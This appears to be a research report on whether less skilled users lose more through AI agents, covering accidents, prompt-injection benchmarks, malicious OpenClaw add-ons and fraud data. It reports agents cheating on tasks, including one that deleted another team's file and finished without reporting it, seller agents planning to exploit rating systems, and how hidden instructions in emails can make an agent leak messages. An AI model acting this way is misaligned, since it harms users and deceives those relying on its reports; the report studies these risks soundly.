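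A very cautious user might have added "don't change anything" to the question about the flight, but few people would expect to need this when asking for information. Withholding permission to cancel or pay would be more reliable, if the product allows that. In both cases, the agent seems to be at fault. More precise instructions might have reduced the risk, but it would be odd to call either person unskilled for not giving them.

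Skill may matter more when people try to get their money back. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls legal protection for agents' purchasing mistakes murky. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that when a booking goes wrong, the company behind the AI may blame the customer's settings or an ambiguous prompt. A vague instruction could then both make a mistake more likely and weaken the user's claim for a refund. This inference is plausible, but these sources don't show that anyone has lost a claim this way.

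Three of these four cases involve a founder, an AI researcher and an investor. Other complaints about Instinct in the AI Incident Database come largely from similar people. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, disconnected Instinct after she reported that it had sent a harmless email from her account without asking. Such people get new agents early, give them access to a lot, and have followers who spread their complaints. Their accidents show that expertise does not guarantee safety, but not that experts have more accidents than novices, because a retired teacher who lost her photos the same way might have told only her family.

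### Young people, digital skill and online harm

Research on young people online has separated exposure to risk from harm for much longer. *The outcomes of gaining digital skills for young people's lives and wellbeing* (Livingstone, Mascheroni and Stoilova, 2021) reviewed 34 survey studies of 12- to 17-year-olds, about a third of which dealt with risks. Greater digital skill was indirectly linked to greater exposure to risk, but any link to harm was unclear. The usual explanation for the greater exposure is that skilled young people do more online and so encounter more of everything, including risks. Information skills, such as judging a source, were linked to good outcomes, while technical skills were linked to mixed or even negative ones.

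All 34 studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so they could not show which came first. *Digital skills among children and youth* (Machackova, Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,660 children in six European countries from 2021 to 2023. In simple comparisons, children who rated their skills higher in the first year were more likely to meet online risks by the second. They were also generally less upset by those risks. For instance, children with good technical skills were less likely to be upset after sexting.

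The finding about harm is fragile because it comes from small groups of children, the effects are small, and at least one result points the other way. Among children who came across hateful content by accident, those with weaker technical and information skills were more likely to say it had not upset them. Perhaps the more skilled children better understood what they saw.

Machackova and colleagues surveyed the same children three times, so they could also test whether a child's exposure rose when that child's own skills did. Lasting differences between children, such as a taste for risk, cannot explain a link of this kind. The study found only one such link. As children got better at creating online content, they saw more material that could harm their health, such as posts promoting drugs or extreme diets, both on purpose and by accident. These children also searched for more health information,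 which may be how they came across the harmful material. But most skills grew little over the three years and few children had encountered any one risk, so the study could easily have missed other effects.

*Digital Skills' Role in Intended and Unintended Exposure to Harmful Online Content* (Tercova and Smahel, 2025) used the first wave of the same project, with 3,934 adolescents in four countries. Young people who knew more about how the internet works reported more unintended exposure to harmful content, but no more intended exposure. The odds ratio for exposure at least once a month was 6.66, but it compares the two extremes of the knowledge scale, and the scale's six questions did not measure any single thing very well (reliability 0.42, where 1 would be perfect).

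Tercova and Smahel also note that bad experiences may teach young people about online risks, so exposure could be causing the knowledge. Alternatively, knowledgeable teenagers may recognise harmful content more readily and therefore report more of it. That would be the same bias as in the table above, where the expert reports more failures partly because they notice more of them.

Leen d'Haenens, who leads the wider project, told the EU's research service CORDIS that people with better digital skills take more risks online but also cope better. However, CORDIS also reports that in the project's interviews with vulnerable adolescents, skilled use led to riskier behaviour in some cases. The Centre for Digital Inclusion reviewed 30 studies of young people's digital literacy, resilience and wellbeing, and introduces the review by saying that nobody knows whether or how the three are connected.

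The parallel with agents supports the idea that skill raises exposure, but it is weaker evidence that skill reduces harm. Harm in these surveys mostly means being upset, and a teenager who sees something upsetting knows about it, while an agent's user may never learn that anything went wrong. Coping is more comparable to recovery from an agent's mistake, since both begin after the event. Lemkin's rollback and Davidov's call to Apple suggest that skilled or persistent people gain a good deal during recovery, although two cases can't show how much.

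### The data that would settle the question

None of the studies discussed here compares how much users of different skill levels lose through agents. Anthropic's analysis of expertise in Claude Code sessions comes closest, but it measured success, and a failed coding session is not necessarily an accident. The experiment with planted defects measured only one term of the formula, the share missed. Mittal and colleagues surveyed only frequent users and call for similar work on people with less experience.

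On this evidence, less skilled users probably have more accidents per task of the same difficulty, mainly because they miss more failures and perhaps also because they recover less. Skilled users may well have more accidents in total, however. Both conclusions are tentative, and the size of the gap is unknown.

Researchers could do much better by measuring each term separately. They would test people's delegation skill before anyone knew how their agents would perform, so that good results could not inflate the skill scores. With permission, they would log how many tasks each person delegated, how long the tasks were and what the agent had the power to do. Independent reviewers would examine a random sample of finished tasks, including ones the user was happy with, because users don't complain about failures they miss. Finally, the researchers would track losses for several months to see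 what people recovered, and would keep tracking people who stopped using agents.

The review of finished tasks need not be large. If novices missed six failures per 100 tasks and experts missed one, about 210 tasks from each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, provided that each task came from a different person. If the true figures were three and one, the review would need about 770 tasks from each group. Comparing financial losses would take far more people, since a few large losses could account for most of the total.

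Companies that run agents already hold much of the log data. Mittal and colleagues propose that these companies share privacy-protecting "delegation traces", which pair what a user expected with what the agent did. Outsiders could use these traces to compare novices and experts on the same kind of task if the data included a test of each user's skill. Otherwise, the traces would mostly cover the people who use agents the most.

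## Are less skilled users more exposed to scams when an agent acts for them?

The accidents with Replit, OpenClaw and Cowork involved no attacker. In a scam, an attacker can deceive either the user or the agent acting for them. No published study seems to have compared how much skilled and unskilled users lose to scams through their agents. For now, any answer has to be inferred from research on how often attackers can fool agents and from US agencies' records of who loses money to ordinary fraud.

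### Three routes to a loss

Take the hotel booking again. A caller who claims to work for the hotel might persuade the user that the deposit failed, and the user then tells the agent to pay it again to a new account. Or nobody contacts the user, and the agent books a room on a fake travel site. Or the user installs an add-on that promises hotel discounts and copies their saved passwords. The user's three jobs offer different defences in each case:

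| Route | Specifying | Supervising | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer deceives the user, who tells the agent to pay | A limit from before the scam, such as no payments to new recipients | Little help, because the payment looks right to the user | May prevent a second payment |
| A fake shop, a manipulative page or another agent deceives the agent | Naming acceptable sellers, or withholding permission to pay | Noticing an unfamiliar seller in the approval prompt | Calling the real hotel and disputing the charge |
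| The user installs a malicious add-on or gives an impostor access | Keeping passwords and accounts out of the agent's reach | Little help, because the theft can happen in the background | Removing the add-on and changing passwords |

Delegation skill hardly helps once a scammer has convinced the user, because recognising a scam is a different skill. A good delegator will describe the fraudulent payment clearly, approve it and confirm that it arrived. Using an agent may also remove a chance to reconsider, since entering a bank transfer by hand takes a few minutes and an agent can do it in seconds.

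A user's skill helps more when the scam deceives the agent rather than the user, but mostly before and after the deception. A user who allows the agent to use only the hotel's own website has ruled out nearly every fake one. A user who reads the approval prompt might notice an unfamiliar travel site, although a good fake may convince the user too.

### How often hidden instructions fool an agent

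Researchers have measured prompt injection better than any other method of deceiving agents. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it has to work out which parts are instructions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox that contains an attacker's email. Hidden text in the email asks for a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent forwards them as though the user had requested it.

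An attacker can send the same email, with hidden instructions for an AI agent, to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Most scams need a person who will believe a story, but the risk here depends on what the agent reads and what it has permission to do, not on the user's credulity. Anthropic notes, in an account of its browser defences, that any web page, embedded document or advertisement can carry such instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user doing anything.

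The system card's best comparison between companies is a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan developed with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or spend money. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest.

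Anthropic published this comparison, but the conditions did not obviously favour its models, which ran without their special safeguards against injection. A bigger problem is that scores go out of date as attackers find new methods. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September system card reported 4.8% for the same model, after new scenarios and attacks were added. Other parts of the test also changed, so the new attacks may not explain all of the increase.

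Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the result depends on the attacker:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Using a browser (110 scenarios) | 2.64% | 0% |
| Controlling a computer's screen (14 scenarios) | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, earlier attacker (40 scenarios) | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker (40 scenarios) | 56.87% | 12.80% |

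The browser test is closest to what a shopper's agent does, and its result of zero failures in 110 scenarios is encouraging. But professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who adapted to the current model and its safeguards might do better. Even for these attacks, the result is statistically compatible with failures in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

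The result for the stronger coding attacker overstates the risk to a typical user. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it would face and gave it 200 attempts at each, which no ordinary scammer would get. The real risk is probably much closer to the browser figure, though nobody has measured it on the open web.

Cross reports an October figure from OpenAI of 97.13% robustness to instructions in outside content for its GPT-6 Sol model, which means about one attack in 35 succeeded. If a user's agent met ten attacks of this strength in a year, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one would work is about 25%. Ten may be far too many or too few, since it is not known how often ordinary users' agents encounter serious attacks. OpenAI's figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's because they come from different tests.

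Prompt injection has quickly become a smaller problem. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark covered by The Decoder, strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

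These tests used no human participants, so they can't show whether unskilled users suffer more injections, but they do show that the choice of product matters a great deal. Two people who give identical instructions could face attack success rates of 1% and 50% on the same attacks, and neither would see any sign of this while using the agent. Price is not a reliable guide. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, resisted the browser attacks better than Fable 5.1 (0.28% against 2.64%). *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports an improvement in the company's budget range.

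A user could read the system card, pick the most resistant model and still get a less resistant one for part of the task. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model takes over. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the stronger coding test went through that older model, as did 20 of the 29 in the browser test.

### Agents as gullible customers

A dishonest seller can exploit an agent that shops poorly, even without hidden instructions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted either Mexican food or a contractor, and asked for one to three items at a good price with one or two extra features, such as outdoor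 seating. The shopping agent had to search for businesses, question their agents, compare offers and pay.

The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value was twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $15 on average, a customer who paid $15 gained $15 if the restaurant was suitable, but lost the whole $15 if it lacked the outdoor seating they had asked for. This rule is harsh for restaurants but fair for scams, where the buyer often gets nothing.

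When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All of them tended to accept the first offer, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

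A fake shop could exploit an agent's habit of accepting the first offer by always replying first. A user could guard against this by naming a few trusted shops, or by telling the agent to collect several offers before paying. Less skilled users seem less likely to think of either. However, Bansal and colleagues did not test whether a vague request leads to a worse seller, or whether a careful one protects the buyer. They generated all the requests themselves, and all were complete.

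The team also had businesses try to manipulate the shopping agents with fake awards, invented customer reviews, false health warnings about competitors and prompt injection. They report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, though newer models have since replaced all of these. The first three tactics are familiar from advertising and work on people too, so an agent may be no more likely than its user to fall for them.

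Checking a seller's reputation, the usual advice to human shoppers, may protect buyers less in a market full of agents. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online shopping with AI sellers and looked for signs in their reasoning that they intended to abuse the rating system, though nobody had told them to. Intentions to drop a damaged identity and return under a new one appeared at a rate of 63.4%, and plans to exploit the period before buyers' feedback arrives appeared at 43.4%. These rates measure intentions in a simulation, not completed frauds. A new seller with no bad reviews may therefore deserve more suspicion than an inexperienced shopper might think.

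### Malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's library

Users of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, can extend it with add-ons from a public library called ClawHub. Each add-on, or "skill", contains written instructions for the agent and sometimes program code. An add-on stays installed, so a malicious one can influence every later task, whereas a malicious web page affects an agent only when the agent reads it.

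In late January 2026 the security firm Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, and on 1 February disclosed a coordinated campaign called ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The add-ons installed programs that stole saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the digital keys that programmers use to reach servers and AI services. Publishing an add-on required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

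*SkillGate* (2026) puts the 1,184 at roughly a fifth of the library. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analysed all 66,157 add-ons available on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. If the estimate of a fifth is right, the library had grown about elevenfold by then, which would explain most of the fall in the proportion. The 627 is a minimum because it counts only add-ons that the researchers' tools flagged and a manual review confirmed.

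A non-technical user who opened ClawHub in early 2026 would have had few useful clues:

- **Names and popularity.** The attackers chose names that resembled those of popular add-ons, and inflated download counts and ratings to appear above the genuine ones.
- **Other people's opinions.** Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 77.86% of add-ons had no stars and no comments.
- **Permissions.** Of the add-ons they could read, 85.06% showed signs of using privileged access. A request for broad access therefore does little to distinguish a thief from an ordinary tool.
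- **Security scans.** Three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 add-ons that all of them had examined, or 38%.

Disagreement between scanners makes a warning hard to interpret. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of add-ons that at least one of three scanners had rated malicious. More than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. Some of those lone warnings must have been false alarms. In the April study, for example, researchers confirmed about a quarter of the 2,473 suspects found by automated screening. A clean result doesn't guarantee that an add-on is safe either. *MalSkills* (2026) found 400 malicious add-ons across seven libraries, and 262 of them were in three libraries that advertise security checks.

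A programmer could read an add-on's instructions and code before installing it, which most people can't do, but this wouldn't prevent every attack. The guide for non-technical users also describes one in which someone stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used software package, and released a malicious version. An OpenClaw user who chose only legitimate add-ons could still have received it, because other software installs such packages automatically.

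These studies examined add-on libraries rather than their users, so they don't show whether novices installed more malicious add-ons than experts did. Experts may well have been more exposed, because they are probably more likely to use OpenClaw and to try many add-ons, and much of what ClawHavoc stole was the kind of thing programmers have. A novice who installs no add-ons is safe from malicious ones even if they can't recognise one.

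Removing dangerous add-ons from the library also helps all later users equally. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 confirmed add-ons were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, 19 labelled "malicious" and four "suspicious". But removal does not undo a theft, and people who had already installed an add-on would still have had to learn that it was dangerous.

### Who loses money to fraud now

Nearly all the scams in official fraud statistics took place without an agent, but the statistics still indicate who might be deceived into giving an agent a bad instruction. Measured by money lost, older people appear most exposed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reports that losses among people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. Among people aged 80 and over who lost money, the median loss was above $1,600, much higher than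 among younger adults. FBI figures for 2025, reported by Fox News, show that people over 60 lost $7.7 billion to internet crime, more than any other age group.

Younger people appear to fall victim to fraud more often than older people, but they lose less money. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, an article on the consumer site Fraud.org, uses FTC data to show that 51% of people aged 19 and under who complained had lost money, compared with 21% of those aged 80 and over. The typical loss was $189 in the younger group and $1,650 in the older one. In the FBI data, people in their thirties and forties filed more complaints than the over-60s but lost less in total.

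Wealth probably explains much of why older people report larger losses to scams. Their complaints more often involve retirement funds and investment accounts, where one deception can lead to a very large transfer. A teenager with $200 who makes the same mistake can lose only $200. A large loss is therefore poor evidence that a person was easy to deceive.

The 51% and 21% are shares of complaints, not of people who encountered a scam, so they don't directly measure gullibility either. Older people may be more inclined to report attempts they saw through, which would lower their percentage even if they were just as easy to fool. Recognising more attempts would also lower it, and that would count in their favour, but complaints alone can't separate the two explanations.

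Age is also missing from much of the data. In 2025 people aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion and younger adults $2.3 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. These losses total $6.6 billion, well under half of the $15.9 billion that consumers reported to the FTC, presumably because many complaints don't state an age. Many victims don't report their losses. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* gives the FTC's upper estimate of older people's actual losses, about 34 times what they reported in 2024. An estimate that far above the reported losses depends heavily on assumptions about victims who don't report.

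None of these official figures shows losses by education or digital skill, the characteristics that matter most here. Contrary to the stereotype, PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that younger, affluent and college-educated people face the highest exposure to scams, based on an industry survey. This finding concerns exposure rather than losses, and a trade publisher's survey is weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed study. But it fits the research on young people, which also linked greater skill to greater exposure.

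The Dutch performance tests showed that age is a poor proxy for skill, so the fraud statistics support only a narrow conclusion about agents. If an agent makes a payment for someone a scammer has deceived, older victims will probably lose more each time because they have more to lose. It is unclear whether they will be victims more often.

Older people may be particularly vulnerable to impostors who ask for access to a computer. The FTC finds that they are more likely than younger adults to lose money to tech support scams, in which a caller pretends to fix a computer. If the computer has an agent on it, a caller who gains control might also gain the agent's access to email and payment cards. This last point is an inference, since the FTC's figures do not show whether victims had an agent.

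### Could an agent catch scams its user would miss?

An agent could also help its user spot scams, though the argument so far treats it as an extra weakness. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary users help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, negotiate terms and challenge unfair charges. They write that many harms persist online because individuals lack the time or information to respond.

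A good enough agent could leave less skilled users better protected from scams than they are now, because the people who are worst at spotting scams would have the most to gain. According to PYMNTS, more than eight in ten reported scams involve impersonation, and nearly two-thirds of victims send money within 24 hours. An agent could look up a hotel's real phone number, notice that a website's address is slightly wrong, or suggest waiting a day. It doesn't panic when a caller says a room will be gone in ten minutes. In Bansal and colleagues' market, agents that searched for themselves did better than a simulated shopper who chose the cheapest suitable menu without asking about anything else. This is evidence that agents can ask useful questions for a buyer, although the test did not involve detecting fraud.

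But an agent can detect a scam only from the information it has access to, and most agents do not listen to phone calls. Among older Americans, scams that began with a phone call had a median loss of $2,210, compared with $650 for those that began on social media. When the victim asks for a transfer, the agent may see only a normal-looking payment from its legitimate user. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that current systems comply with any request that does not trigger a hard safety violation, many would send the money. An agent that read every message and listened to every call would catch more scams, but its users would have less privacy.

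The user also has to believe the warning. A scammer can tell the victim in advance that the agent will raise a false alarm. Frequent false alarms would make this easier, because users would learn to ignore warnings just as they learn to ignore approval prompts. An agent that can block payments can also block a legitimate one, a serious failure for someone trying to pay rent.

No published trial appears to have tested whether agents reduce their users' losses to fraud. A fairly simple trial could first test how well participants recognise scams and how well they delegate, then give everyone the same budget for a series of purchases. Half would shop alone and half with an agent. Some of the shops would be fake, and in some rounds an actor would phone with an urgent request for money. Researchers would count both the payments that reached scammers and the legitimate purchases that failed. The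 agent would narrow the gap between more and less skilled users if it cut losses most among those who scored worst at recognising scams, and widen it if it mainly helped those who knew to ask "is this shop real?"

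## Will better models close the gap without help?

Models are improving fast enough that some differences in skill may stop mattering before anyone tries to reduce them. For example, if every agent checked whether a shop was real without being told to, it would no longer matter which users knew to ask. Differences in how well users specify a task are the most likely to fade, because a better model can work out more of what a vague request meant. Differences in how well users check the agent's work seem more likely to persist. The experiments that people usually cite as good news for less skilled workers may not apply to delegation, because they tested AI that helped workers do a task, not agents with the authority to do it for them.

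### How a better agent could make up for a weaker user

Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less once people can delegate harder tasks in ordinary language. In the short run, though, they write that setting complex goals and managing delegation over many steps may take a high level of digital literacy. They cite ChatGPT as a precedent for the later change, because it spread much faster in low- and middle-income countries than earlier, more technical AI tools did.

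ChatGPT's growth is good evidence that a plain-language interface helps people start using AI, but it doesn't show how well they use it. Participants in the used-car experiment could also write in ordinary language, yet who wrote the instructions still accounted for most of the variation in results. With a plain-language interface, users don't have to learn commands and menus, but they still have to decide what to ask for, unless the agent can work that out too.

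A better agent might manage it. Given "book me a cheap hotel near the beach", it could look up what the user paid on past trips, ask whether the dates are firm, and pick a refundable rate because plans often change. It could also make fewer mistakes of its own. The invented novice and expert from the discussion of accidents show how much each change would help. The novice's agent failed in 10% of tasks and the expert's in 5%, and the two users missed 60% and 20% of those failures:

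| | Novice's missed failures per 1,000 tasks | Expert's missed failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60 | 10 |
| Agent that handles vague requests as well as clear ones | 30 | 10 |
| The same agent with a tenth as many errors | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the novice still misses three times as many failures as the expert because neither has got better at checking. But the difference between them has fallen from 50 per 1,000 tasks to 2. The optimistic argument can therefore hold even if users remain unequally skilled, but only if failures become so rare that checking seldom matters and people don't respond by delegating far more.

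### Experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most

In the best-known study of this kind, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support workers who got an AI assistant that suggested questions to ask and ways to explain an answer. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that productivity rose by 15% overall, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. People two months into the job did about as well with the assistant as colleagues with more than six months' experience did without it. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the firm's best workers, so it may have passed their know-how on to the others.

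All those workers did the same job for the same kind of employer, which limits how much they could differ in education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) therefore ran an experiment outside any firm. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and grouped them by whether they had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree or other course. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

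Without AI, 65% of the better-educated participants found the root cause of the problem, compared with 50% of the less educated. With AI, the figures were 88% and 84%. On the overall score, the gap fell by about three-quarters, from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139. It is fairly certain that the gap narrowed, but the 95% confidence interval for the narrowing is wide, running from 0.17 to 0.65 standard deviations, or from about a third of the original gap to slightly more than all of it. A language model graded the replies. Two economics students graded a sample by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and gave very similar marks.

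Some skill differences remained even though everyone had the same assistant. Cruces and colleagues found in the chat logs that better-educated participants gave the assistant more specific instructions and worked with it in a more structured way. They were also more likely to draw on its text to write their own reply instead of copying it whole.

Copying did not lower scores in this experiment, which makes it the closest of these experiments to delegation. Cruces and colleagues sorted the people with AI by how heavily they used the assistant and how much effort they put in themselves. Among heavy users, those who made little effort scored as well on the reply as those who worked hard. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without the assistant. Heavy users who had worked hard scored 0.89 standard deviations above people who had used the assistant little and made little effort.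 Heavy users who had made little effort scored only 0.22 standard deviations above that same group, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

Participants chose how hard to work, so the comparison can't prove that effort caused the understanding. It does show that people can hand in good work about a problem they don't understand very well. This does them no harm while the AI is right. But if the AI had blamed the wrong cause, the people who copied its answer would presumably have been the least likely to notice.

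In both studies, a person could also check what the AI produced before anyone else saw it. The support workers read each suggestion before a customer saw it, and the participants in Argentina could read their reply before sending it. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge the levelling effect in studies like these but think it "far from clear" that it would persist with agents that run whole workflows with little human input. Lichtinger raises a related objection in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, arguing that such experiments mostly capture workers getting help from AI and provide less evidence about AI that replaces the worker.

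Delegation could narrow or widen the gap. When a person contributes less to a task, their skill has less effect on the result if all goes well, so agents might equalise typical results even more than assistants do. But when an agent acts on its own answer, a user who doubts that answer has no chance to reject it first. The gap might then shrink in typical cases and grow when something goes wrong, and an experiment that scores only average performance would miss this.

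### When stronger users gained more

In Kenya, AI advice seems to have widened the gap. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, giving a random group access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4. The published version found no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

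The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they chose to follow different suggestions. A model better at interpreting poorly worded questions would not have fixed that, since wording was apparently not the problem. The weaker owners may have judged the advice badly, or they may have lacked the money to act on the better suggestions, which is a disadvantage in resources rather than skill. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might offer fewer suggestions that can hurt a struggling business.

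An agent could carry out its own advice, which might help owners if their own choices were the problem. But if the assistant's advice was risky for small, fragile businesses, an agent would remove the owner's last chance to ignore it. The experiment does not show which of these was the problem.

Cruces and colleagues review several other studies in which, as in Kenya, AI helped stronger performers more. Daniotti and colleagues, using data on more than 160,000 software developers, found that experienced programmers got most of the productivity gains from AI and early-career ones got little. Roldan found that AI helped abler debaters more in a university debating competition. Answering a support query or writing a business email has a fairly clear standard of success that AI can often meet by itself, whereas running a shop or winning a debate depends more on choosing among plausible suggestions.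 That difference would explain most of the pattern, though programming fits less neatly, and the studies differ in many other ways.

In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) built an economic model in which workers either do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of the cases they studied, improving the machine first reduced inequality between workers and then increased it. The result depends on how workers' skills at different tasks are correlated and how those skills compare with the machine's.

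An invented example shows how better AI can close a gap between workers and then reopen it. Suppose a worker's output is their writing score multiplied by their judgement score. Ann scores 2 for writing and 4 for judgement, so she produces 8. Ben scores 8 and 2, so he produces 16. An AI that writes at level 4 helps Ann but not Ben, who already writes better than it does, and they both produce 16. An AI that writes at level 10 helps them both, and Ann now produces 40 to Ben's 20. Both have gained from the second AI, but they are unequal again, now only because their judgement differs.

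Cruces and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result. GPT-4.1 was very good at the tasks that held less educated participants back, such as organising an argument and writing fluently. As models improve at other tasks, the gains could shift towards the better educated.

### Bigger tasks for better agents

People who trust an agent more tend to give it more to do, which may be why the complaints on Reddit shifted from ignored instructions to runs that would not end. Companies encourage people to delegate more. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes tools like ChatGPT Work as taking on entire projects, while earlier tools answered questions. Early testers of the new models complained of unproductive loops and of agents that declared a task complete too soon, though OpenAI believes some testers missed last-minute improvements.

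Longer tasks can cancel out an improvement in reliability. At 95% accuracy per step, the agent in the earlier example completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. But if its user then delegates 100-step jobs, the figure drops back to 37%, and the user has five times as much work to check. The calculation again ignores corrections, so it is too pessimistic for agents that test their own work. Only usage data could show how far people lengthen their tasks when agents improve.

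Different tasks require different kinds of judgement from the user. Someone who delegates a hotel booking has to check the rate and cancellation policy, while delegating a whole holiday means judging whether the connections are realistic, whether the insurance covers the diving trip and whether anyone needs a visa. The agent may get nearly all of this right, but the user sees only the finished itinerary and won't think to check whether the agent considered visas unless they know that visas might be required. In the studies of checking, knowledge of the task seemed to matter more than practice with AI, and it would probably matter even more for larger tasks.

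### Who gets the better-behaved model

So far the argument has treated "better models" as if everyone got the same one. In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing safety tests that show how much models differ. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means fooling whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results:

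| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

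Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and 25 scenarios are a small sample of what people ask agents to do. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks.

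Cheating by agents especially affects people who check work poorly, because an agent that cheats usually appears to have succeeded. Inspecting the work can reveal the shortcut, but users who rely on the agent's report have almost no chance of finding it. Similarly, people in Project Deal did not notice the disadvantage of having a weaker model.

Price is a bad guide to which model will cheat. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for "your hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol for everyday work, but the two cheat at nearly the same rate. Google's Flash models have also traditionally been its cheaper ones, so budget models appear near both ends of the table. Models with open weights, which anyone can download without paying, did badly as a group, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two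 closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse.

There is also no single ranking of models from safe to unsafe. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection but cheated more than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A user would have to decide which risk matters more for the job, and few people choosing an assistant know that either ranking exists.

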